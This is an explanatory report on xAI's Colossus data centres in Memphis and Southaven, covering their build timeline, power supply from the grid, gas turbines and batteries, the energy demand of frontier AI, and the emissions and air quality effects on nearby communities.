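# xAI's Colossus in Memphis and the energy demand of frontier AI

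## How was Colossus built in 122 days, and where did its electricity come from?

Colossus is a group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, that train and run artificial intelligence models. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in March 2023 to develop the chatbot Grok, opened the first of them in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it. The project matters beyond Memphis because frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, are trained on the largest computing clusters in existence, and such a cluster can need as much electricity as a city. xAI had its chips in place before the local grid could power them, so it made up the shortfall by burning gas.

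Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts measure the rate at which a site uses or supplies electricity. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Colossus 1, the original data centre, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road, in an industrial park in south-west Memphis. The much larger Colossus 2 is on Tulane Road in the Whitehaven neighbourhood, just north of the Mississippi state line, and takes most of its power from a gas plant across the line in Southaven.

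Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, delivers grid electricity in Memphis. It buys that power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned company, and is TVA's largest customer. A very large new load needs approval from both. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, explained in LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) that TVA has an "obligation to serve", so it always says yes to a local utility, but it can decide when to supply the power and on what conditions. The difficulty for xAI was how soon TVA would supply it.

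### The 122 days

On 2 September 2024, Musk wrote on X that the xAI team had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online that weekend, and added, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (reproduced in Fortune, 2024). The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training AI models. Counting back 122 days from that weekend, 31 August and 1 September, gives a start date of 1 or 2 May. This agrees with xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute*, which puts the groundbreaking in May 2024.

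Other dates in circulation refer to different events. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024) carried an earlier post, from 22 July, in which Musk announced that training had started at about 4:20 that morning. Counting back 122 days from then gives 22 March. Musk chose Memphis in March, by one account after about a week's thought, and the public first heard of the project in June.

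| Possible start in 2024 | Why someone might choose it | Days to 22 July (Musk announces that training has begun) | Days to 31 August (Musk's date for the full cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Musk chose Memphis that month | 122 | 162 |
| 1 May | xAI dates the groundbreaking to May | 82 | 122 |
| 5 June | Public announcement | 47 | 87 |

The evidence better supports counting the 122 days from May to the end of August, because xAI names May as the start and Musk attached the number to the late-August milestone. That count excludes the search for a site and any planning and ordering done in March and April.

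The July launch probably involved only part of the machine. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024) cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, of about 32,000 GPUs on site at the time, with the rest due by the end of the year. The article described it as unlikely that training had begun, because a new cluster first needs debugging. The July and September posts make most sense as two stages of one start-up, first with some of the chips and then with all of them.

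Even the later date is Musk's own claim, and the electricity figures make it unclear what "online" meant. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that 100,000 GPUs would need around 155 MW. In July the site had 8 MW from the grid, with perhaps 50 MW more to come. Either xAI had brought in close to 100 MW of its own generation by the end of August, or the chips were not all running at full power at the same time.

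Accounts of the build often cite a second figure, 19 days, which comes from a podcast interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the speed of the installation. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* called the remark "a little misleading", since it covers only the time from setting up the hardware to its first use in training. According to an NVIDIA press release (2024), the building and the supercomputer together took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, so the 122 days include the 19. If training did start on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July, about nine weeks after the groundbreaking, and the time before it arrived was spent preparing the building, its cooling and its power.

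xAI could do that work in nine weeks mainly because it used an existing building. According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, Musk said in February 2025 that suppliers had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, a delay that meant "losing is a certainty". xAI therefore looked for an empty factory in good condition. The Electrolux plant had 785,000 square feet of floor (about 73,000 square metres). Electrolux had opened it in 2012 and closed it in 2020, and a property investor had bought it for $35 million in December 2023. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, xAI considered eight locations before choosing this one, and the industrial park around it already had power infrastructure. A large natural gas main also served the site.

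The use of an existing building affects how impressive the 122 days is. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, compares that time with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre. But the benchmark is for a "greenfield" project, one that begins on bare land, and SpaceX acknowledges in the same passage that Colossus 1 reused the shell of a factory. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as "erected from scratch", which is fair for the machine, but the building already existed.

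A comparison with rival AI clusters is more useful. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, while large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. By that standard, xAI was two and a half times as fast, rather than six times. Yet SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2, half the time in Bisnow's account, so the build time depends heavily on when the count starts and how much capacity is required at the end.

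The same caution applies to the expansion of Colossus 1. xAI advertises that it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, but it also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the completion of that work in February 2025. The initial 122-day build and the 92-day expansion add up to 214 days, so about two months fall outside both periods.

### Power at Colossus 1

The factory's existing grid connection could deliver 8 MW, about a twentieth of what the first 100,000 GPUs needed. xAI made up part of the difference with gas generators, each the size of a semi-trailer and rated at 2.5 MW. *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center is powered by massive* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) estimates that these generators provided 35 MW in late July 2024, which implies 14 of them. With the grid's 8 MW, the site had 43 MW, enough to run about 32,000 H100s at somewhat below full power. That matches SemiAnalysis's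 estimate of the number of chips there.

Electricity that a data centre's owner generates at or beside the site is called on-site generation, or behind-the-meter power, because it never passes through the utility's meter. At Colossus 1, xAI soon generated most of this power with larger gas turbines of about 16 MW each, which arrived on trailers and ran without air permits. These temporary turbines later became the subject of much argument.

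TVA's board approved a grid supply of more than 100 MW to xAI in November 2024, about two months after Musk had declared the cluster complete. Lyash required xAI to join a demand response programme, under which large customers cut their consumption when the system is short of power. The company promised to install Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, and to show that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA.

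After the power was approved, xAI still needed a substation to receive it. A substation steps electricity down from the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a building can use. Doug McGowen, who runs MLGW, told the Memphis City Council on 7 January 2025 that one still had to be built, at xAI's expense, to deliver the first 150 MW. A request for another 150 MW was under review, and McGowen could not say when or whether that load would come online. By then xAI had announced plans for a million GPUs in the city. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*, reported McGowen's warning that such an expansion might be impossible without new infrastructure, because power lines can carry only so much before they endanger service to everyone else. "It is a physics problem, not a political problem," McGowen told the council. xAI had not yet given MLGW any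 formal details to study.

The first substation, which provided the 150 MW connection, went into service between January and autumn 2025, most likely in the spring. McGowen's testimony rules out the November 2024 date given in some accounts, which probably confuse TVA's vote with the substation's completion. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025) reports that the substation had just gone live, with 150 MW of Megapacks as backup. *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, from the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, says that about half the turbines would stay to power the second phase of GPUs until another substation opened in autumn 2025, and would then serve only as backup.

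In the spring of 2025, flights organised by the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 gas turbines at the site, with a combined capacity of 422 MW. Thermal images showed at least 33 of them giving off heat, though they may have been running well below capacity. At full output, the turbines alone could have supplied more than the data centre's total power, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put at about 300 MW that September.

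xAI then cut the fleet back. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt* (2025) listed 12 at the Memphis site in September, with a capacity of roughly 190 MW between them. With the grid supplying 150 MW of a load near 300 MW, gas or batteries had to cover the other half whenever the machine ran flat out.

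The second 150 MW took longer than the Chamber had forecast. As late as August 2026, MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined, according to local reporting summarised in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The first substation alone could deliver nearly that much. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) dates TVA's approval of the second block to 2026, which would explain the delay, but does not identify the public records it relies on.

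### Power at Colossus 2

xAI hardly used the city grid at its second site, a building of about a million square feet in Whitehaven that it bought in March 2025 for almost $80 million. MLGW said in July that it was supplying around half a megawatt to the address under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer, according to a statement reproduced in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*.

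The power came from Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant on Stanton Road in the summer of 2025 through an affiliate named MZX Tech. It began installing gas turbines there, which the state allowed to run for up to 12 months without air permits. The electricity crosses the state line to the data centre. In September 2025 Tom's Hardware listed seven turbines of more than 35 MW each for Southaven. By July 2026 the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW, Scientific American reported, comparable to that of the largest power stations in Mississippi.

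xAI intends to replace that temporary fleet with a permanent plant of 41 turbines and about 1.2 gigawatts. At least 27 of the turbines were under construction in July 2026. The permanent plant will thus have about a third less capacity than the temporary machines had that month, even as xAI goes on adding chips, so a grid connection for Colossus 2 would be more than a convenience.

xAI went to TVA directly for one. Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*, reported the request, and on 20 August 2026 TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW for MZX Tech. Under the arrangement the affiliate buys from TVA itself, without MLGW in between, and xAI builds the transmission lines and transformers. The board did not disclose an upper limit.

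On 29 November 2026 Musk announced on X that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Lines of that voltage are built to carry bulk power over long distances, but the voltage alone does not determine how much power will flow. The gigawatt is Musk's own figure for the supply the link could add, and nobody has measured a draw of that size. Voltgrid News looked for a statement from TVA or MLGW and found none. TVA had not given a capacity or date for the link, or confirmed that the line was carrying power.

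A gigawatt would be up to ten times the minimum that the board approved in August, and about 3 percent of the then-record 34,577 MW that TVA's seven-state system drew at its peak in January 2024. Unless TVA publishes a number, the safest description of Colossus 2 in early December 2026 is a gas-powered data centre with a large grid connection on the way.

### Who uses the machines

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and for two years the electricity went mainly to that purpose. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company that makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. The contracts in SpaceX's prospectus reach further, covering about 325,000 GPUs across both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 GPUs, so something like 100,000 of the rented chips must be at Colossus 2.

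Grok's training has moved to Colossus 2, where xAI also has other tenants. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection, an open-source model start-up, would pay $150 million a month from July 2026 for access to chips there. The turbines and substations in and around Memphis therefore now power the work of several competing AI developers. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement on 90 days' notice, so how that power is divided could change quickly.

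## How much power does frontier AI need, and why did xAI burn gas to get it?

xAI's first grid supply in Memphis was 150 MW, a figure that follows from the number of chips it had bought. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 MW. The chips sit eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory, fans and a network card for each chip, and the cluster also needs switches and storage. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives about 130 MW for the first 100,000 chips, or 1,300 watts each. The supporting hardware therefore takes almost as much power as the chips.

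The 130 MW most likely refers to IT power, which is what the computers alone draw, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, accounts for those in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. On that basis, the cluster needed 156 to 182 MW. The lower figure is close to SemiAnalysis's 155 MW, and since the parts rarely all run at their maximum together, 150 MW could plausibly power the first 100,000 chips.

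A 150 MW load running continuously for a year uses 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), and a one-gigawatt load uses 8.8 TWh. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts the electricity use of all US data centres in 2024 at 177 to 192 TWh. A one-gigawatt campus at full load would add nearly 5 percent to that.

Published figures for Memphis's peak demand range from 2 to 3 gigawatts. Faisal gives about 2, but the higher figure fits better with TVA's revenue from the city. MLGW accounts for roughly 9 percent of TVA's revenue, according to Measured AI, and 9 percent of TVA's record peak is 3.1 gigawatts. Revenue is only a rough guide to peak demand, but if this estimate is close, 150 MW is about a twentieth of the city's peak and a gigawatt is about a third.

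### How fast the demand is growing

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the second site's growth from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. It measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. The last column below shows power divided by capacity.

| Site and date | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
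|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 130 | 100,000 | 1,300 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 239 | 278,000 | 860 |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 490 | 556,000 | 880 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | 840 |

Newer chips cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by about a third, but xAI installed eleven times as much computing, so the power at its largest site rose sevenfold in under two years.

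At 946 MW, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. By November, a 1,037 MW campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle had passed it. It is uncertain which site is larger, because Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures measure how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it actually uses.

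Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Based on the growth of past training runs, it has also projected that the largest run two years ahead could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that would take about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power.

EPRI projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent now. The range comes mainly from different assumptions about how many projects will be built. The low case includes most projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all the projects in both groups, plus 30 percent of those in early planning. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects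 a similar range of 9.5 to 15 percent. The laboratory based its previous study on shipments of chips and equipment rather than lists of projects, so the broad agreement between the two institutions is some evidence for their estimates.

Neither forecast measures how much power AI needs. EPRI estimates that AI uses only 15 to 25 percent of data centre electricity today, or around 1 percent of US consumption. Better chips and algorithms could lower demand by reducing the power each task takes, or raise it by making AI cheap enough that people use far more of it. The power needed for training depends on how large a model a few companies decide to build, while the power needed to serve models grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Forecasters who count buildings can leave these questions open for the years up to about 2030, because developers have already announced most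 of the buildings, but they have much less evidence for later years.

### What speed was worth

The usual argument for on-site gas is that a data centre loses revenue while it waits for a grid connection. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy-data firm Cleanview, compares the four months xAI took with waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid region that includes it. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's founder, Thomas, estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt by two years would forgo more than $20 billion.

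Grid power came sooner in Memphis than in Virginia, however. TVA and MLGW supplied the first 150 MW in May 2025, less than a year after xAI asked for it, so the turbines gained Colossus 1 about eight months. At Cleanview's rate, that time was worth roughly $1 billion, but xAI was not earning at that rate. It was training Grok, and its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Measured AI. In 2024 xAI was spending to compete with other AI developers, so the revenue argument fits its later decisions better than its initial choice to use turbines.

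By 2026 the argument had become much stronger. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year for about 325,000 chips. If those chips need around 510 MW of IT power, as SpaceX's figures for the two sites imply, the rent is about $29 million per megawatt a year, well over twice Cleanview's estimate. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) finds $9 million to $25 million in other companies' contracts.

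Revenue still overstates the cost of waiting, since most of it goes to pay for the chips and some of it would arrive later anyway. The cost of leaving the equipment idle is a stricter test. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or $38 million per megawatt of IT power, which is about $7.6 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years. Modo Energy's illustrative prices are $125 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas engines and $66 for grid power, a difference of about $0.5 million a year for each megawatt used. Even if the premium for xAI's trailer-mounted turbines were several times larger, burning gas would cost the company less than leaving the chips idle. This comparison excludes the pollution, which affects other people.

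It also assumes that the power is reliable. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) quotes someone involved in financing such sites as saying that some run only about 80 percent of the time. Losing a fifth of a year's revenue would cost far more than the premium for gas.

xAI could also get gas power quickly. The efficient turbines that utilities prefer have long waiting lists, and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the first free delivery slots for turbines are now after 2030. But xAI could rent smaller generators on trailers and fuel them from the gas main at Colossus 1.

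### Why the load is hard on turbines

During training, all the chips in a cluster work in step. They calculate at close to full power, then use less while they pause to exchange results. Because hundreds of thousands of chips do this at once, the swings add up instead of averaging out. Holbrook and colleagues describe changes of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at Colossus 1. Engineers at Meta had the same problem while training its Llama models, and SemiAnalysis reports that programmers there added a setting that makes chips do meaningless calculations to keep power use steady. This works, but at gigawatt scale the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

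A turbine turns a generator through a steel shaft. When the electrical load jumps, the generator resists harder, and the shaft twists slightly before the fuel supply can adjust. If the jumps come at a rate close to one of the shaft's natural frequencies, the twisting builds up and wears out the metal. On a large grid, thousands of other machines and customers absorb part of the shock, but a small private plant absorbs all of it. Drops in load can also push a turbine below about half its rated output, where modern low-emission burners stop working properly and emit more nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide.

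CNBC's *How Elon Musk's AI Empire In Memphis Became A Cautionary Tale* (2026) reported that this had happened at Colossus 1. A speaker in the film said the data centre was "blowing out a lot of the natural gas turbines". An unnamed source in Malik's reporting said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that xAI had installed batteries to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to Malik. These reports and Holbrook and colleagues' account of shaft wear make damage likely, but nobody has published maintenance records or a count of failed machines.

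The failures showed that turbines need batteries beside them. The film's larger conclusion is less convincing. The same speaker said xAI learned from the failures that building off the grid "didn't really work", and *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) concludes that the damage drove the company back to TVA. But xAI had asked for grid power in 2024, while it was still starting the machine, and it later built Colossus 2 almost entirely on gas.

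xAI wires its Megapacks in parallel with the load. They discharge when consumption jumps and charge when it drops, so the turbines see a steadier demand. Measured AI credits them with removing over 70 percent of the variation. The work is hard on batteries as well. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, told Malik that some operators have had to replace theirs within months or even weeks.

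It is uncertain how many Megapacks xAI has. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 at Colossus 2 in a satellite image from July 2026, and an unconfirmed count of 1,377 has circulated since. At about 3.9 megawatt-hours each, 720 would store 2.8 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the site for about two hours at a full load of 1.3 gigawatts, including cooling. With 1,377, xAI could run it for four hours, the longest interruption TVA normally asks for. Either number is more than enough to smooth power swings that last less than a second, but the batteries can't replace the turbines because they only store power that something else has generated.

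### Carbon dioxide

The turbines in Southaven are simple-cycle, which means they release their hot exhaust instead of using its heat to run a steam turbine. xAI's permit application for the permanent plant lists potential greenhouse gas emissions of 6.41 million US tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, at a capacity of 1.24 gigawatts. Per gigawatt, that is about 4.7 million metric tonnes a year, or 535 kilograms per megawatt-hour. The annual figures assume full output all year, so actual emissions should be lower.

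TVA has emitted an average of around 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in recent years, a rate kept low mainly by the nuclear reactors that supply about two-fifths of its power. Supplying a constant gigawatt at that rate would emit about 2.6 million tonnes a year. Moving the load to the grid might save around 2 million tonnes a year, but only if TVA could serve it with its present mix. EPRI expects gas to be the main source of new US generation in the near term, and the saving would shrink if TVA burned more gas to supply xAI. More efficient gas plants would still emit less than trailer-mounted turbines.

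### A bridge or a commitment

xAI was an early case of what has become a common plan. Thomas identified 59 US data centre projects that intend to generate their own power, with about 90 gigawatts between them, over a quarter of all planned capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, and xAI had three-quarters of that. Another 1.2 percent of the total was under construction.

Equipment orders suggest that much more on-site power is coming. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for AI data centres. They report that OpenAI is about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas that runs on more than 500 gas engines, that Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation, and that Microsoft has signed for more than 5 gigawatts this year. Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus, although in February Cleanview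 had cited the company as proof that large data centres can be built quickly without on-site gas. Orders can still fall through if a project lacks a permit, a pipeline or a tenant. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that between 5 and 13 gigawatts will be operating by the end of 2027.

New Carlisle, the campus that overtook Colossus 2, reached this scale on power from the utility grid. The industry says it is moving toward on-site gas, but xAI is unusual in how much it has already built and in having relied on temporary turbines.

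Supporters of on-site gas describe it as a bridge, with generators running until the utility connection arrives and then standing by as backup. Colossus 1 broadly followed this pattern, though Cleanview still counted 12 turbines there in May 2026.

At Colossus 2, by contrast, the evidence suggests that gas will be a long-term source of power. A joint venture between xAI and the turbine supplier Solaris rents turbines to the site under a seven-year contract, and the venture is meant to last 15 years. If the data centre grows to 1,531 MW of IT power, it will need about 2,100 MW including cooling. The permanent gas plant and the "almost a gigawatt" of TVA power that Musk has cited would together supply about 2,200 MW. The grid connection would then replace the temporary turbines, but the permanent plant would still have to run near capacity.

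In April 2026, SpaceX also agreed to pay about $2 billion for a fleet of mobile gas turbines, on top of $925 million in turbine purchases due by 2029. Musk has confirmed an order for five much larger turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan, totaling 1.9 gigawatts. Mobile turbines can move to a new site once the grid reaches the old one, so the company can keep burning gas even if each town hosts the turbines only temporarily. They may move next to Arizona, where SpaceX has proposed a campus of up to 6 gigawatts. Gas may again supply power there until the grid can, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

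### What else could have supplied the power

Cutting demand at peak hours is the cheapest alternative, and xAI already does some of it. Its agreement with TVA requires it to reduce its draw by 50 to 80 percent when the grid is short of power, for two to four hours at a time and 24 to 96 hours a year. Even the maximum, 80 percent for 96 hours, would reduce a year's computing by less than 1 percent. Measured AI credits this flexibility with getting xAI its first 150 MW so quickly. But flexibility cannot deliver a gigawatt to a site that lacks the lines and substations to carry it, and it does little for air quality if xAI starts its turbines whenever TVA asks it to cut back.

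Solar panels and batteries could power a data centre without fuel or exhaust, but a large campus would need a great many of them. Crusoe, a data centre developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. A gigawatt campus would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, because panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average. It would also need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night, five times what 720 Megapacks hold, and more to get through a run of cloudy days. A site without a grid connection would need extra safety equipment as well, because batteries and solar panels deliver too little current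 in a short circuit to trip ordinary breakers reliably.

xAI could not have put all that together in Memphis in the summer of 2024. It could have started with fewer chips and added the rest as the grid connection, batteries and solar panels arrived. That would have delayed the full cluster by about eight months, at a time when the company had few paying customers for it.

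## What did the build-out cost and bring the people who live near it?

Burning gas meant xAI didn't have to wait for grid power, but the exhaust went into neighbourhoods where the air was already poor. Boxtown, about 2.5 miles (4 km) east of Colossus 1, is a mostly Black community that freed slaves founded after the Civil War. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) gives its median income as $37,000. An oil refinery, a steel mill and a TVA power station operate nearby.

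The population around the Southaven gas plant is more mixed. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* summarises a Reuters analysis of people living within five miles. On the Tennessee side, which includes Whitehaven, about 94 percent of residents are Black, compared with 52 percent in Shelby County as a whole. On the Mississippi side, 46 percent are Black, compared with 33 percent in DeSoto County. Residents of Colonial Hills, a mixed-income part of Southaven, live close enough to hear the turbines. At least ten schools are within two miles of the turbines, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

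In 2023, Memphis exceeded the federal limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, for the third year in a row, local environmental groups told the county in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). South Memphis leads Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma, according to Wittenberg's *'How come I can't breathe?'* (2025). The American Lung Association gave DeSoto County, across the state line, failing grades for both ozone and particle pollution in 2026, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*.

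### What the turbines emit

The heat of a turbine's flame makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways, and long exposure may contribute to asthma. In sunlight, NOx also helps form ozone, which can trigger asthma attacks. Some NOx turns into fine particles, which pass deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart attacks and early death. Incomplete burning also produces formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes and throat and can cause cancer. These effects are well established, but it is much less certain how much of this pollution the turbines add to the air that people breathe.

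Most published emissions figures are potentials to emit, which engineers calculate by multiplying the manufacturer's emission rate by the turbines' capacity and by the 8,760 hours in a year. If the turbines perform as the manufacturer specifies, actual emissions are lower whenever some of them are idle or run below capacity.

The Southern Environmental Law Center made the best-known estimate for Colossus 1. It also represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing over the Southaven plant. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) covers the first 27 turbines at Southaven. A letter to Musk from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) takes its totals for about 60 turbines there from a later court exhibit. *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki, quotes the county permit for the 15 turbines that xAI kept at Colossus 1. The table uses US tons of 2,000 pounds.

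| Turbines | Source of the estimate | NOx (tons a year) | Formaldehyde (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 35 temporary | Law center, in Chow | 1,200–2,000 | – |
| Colossus 1, 15 permitted | County permit, in *Primary documents* | 87 | – |
| Southaven, first 27 temporary | NAACP | 1,700 | 19 |
| Southaven, 30 temporary, at 80% of capacity | Reuters, in The Next Web | 2,500 | 22 |
| Southaven, about 60 temporary | Court exhibit, in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats | 5,000 | over 40 |

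The permitted turbines at Colossus 1 could emit about 6 tons of NOx each, compared with 34 to 57 tons for each temporary one. Most of the difference comes from selective catalytic reduction, which mixes the exhaust with ammonia over a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Of the first 27 turbines in Southaven, xAI fitted catalysts to the smaller ones but not to the 13 larger ones, which relied on water injection to cool the flame. Much of the NOx was therefore avoidable even with gas as the fuel.

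xAI and its critics give fairly similar totals for NOx emissions. The Nashville radio station WPLN reported that xAI's data imply about 4,400 tons a year from the Southaven turbines, and that an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, estimated 5,300. WPLN ranks the plant above every other NOx source in Tennessee, Mississippi and Arkansas, including TVA's Cumberland coal plant at 3,921 tons. But Cumberland's figure is for actual emissions, while the Southaven figures assume the turbines run at full capacity all year. The turbines would match Cumberland if they ran at 74 to 89 percent of capacity all year, which is plausible because Colossus 2 at full load would need about 90 percent of the 1,445 MW the fleet could supply in June 2026.

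### What researchers have measured

At TIME magazine's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide over South Memphis before and after June 2024. Average concentrations rose by only 3 percent, the magazine reported, but peaks rose by 79 percent immediately around Colossus 1 and by 9 percent in Boxtown. Fu and Sun consider the peaks more relevant to health. They attributed the changes to both xAI and the nearby Allen power plant, because Allen was also running more. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects, and unusual weather on a few days can shift a peak considerably.

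Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis reached a more reassuring result in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They put the emissions xAI had reported into a standard model of how exhaust spreads. They calculated that fine particles, already above the national limit, would rise by about 1 percent and that nitrogen dioxide would stay well below its limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after September 2024.

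The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* pointed out that the modelling holds only if xAI's figures are accurate. The researchers based it on emissions of 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year. The NAACP estimates 580 tons for the first 27 turbines in Southaven, which had less than a fifth more capacity than the 35 at Colossus 1. xAI may have reported figures for a much cleaner set of turbines than the one it was running. The two universities' satellite results conflict less than they seem to, because one team examined nitrogen dioxide and the other fine particles, and turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than particles.

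The City of Memphis commissioned air tests on 13 and 16 June 2025. Contractors sampled ten pollutants for 10 to 13 hours downtown, in Boxtown and in Whitehaven. Mayor Paul Young said the results "showed no dangerous levels of air pollutants", according to the Memphis Flyer. The city called them "definitive and reassuring" but also "only a snapshot in time", MLK50 (2025) reported. "Snapshot" is the better description, for several reasons:

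- The wind blew from the south and southwest, according to All Global News' *Air Quality Tests Near XAI Memphis Data Center*, so it would have carried the exhaust away from Boxtown. The samplers in Boxtown and Whitehaven also stood against buildings, which can block the flow of air.
- The contractors did not test for ozone, as De Chant (2025), in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions*, reported. Ozone forms over hours as exhaust drifts, however, so samplers this close would have missed much of xAI's contribution anyway.
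- The equipment could not detect low concentrations. City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) lists benzene, which causes cancer, as below 11 parts per billion, but city air usually contains less than one.

Batbaatar and colleagues cite two days of laboratory monitoring that June as confirmation of their model. These appear to be the same tests, so they add little independent support.

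The evidence from Southaven is stronger, partly because the plant is much larger. TEMPO, an instrument on a satellite that stays above North America, measures nitrogen dioxide every hour of daylight. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses TEMPO's readings to compare the area before and after the turbines started. Its method was calibrated on power plants with monitors in their stacks. TVA's gas plant in Southaven emitted only about 21 kilograms of NOx an hour in that period, roughly what one of xAI's 25 MW turbines would emit without a catalyst, so it could not have caused much of the increase.

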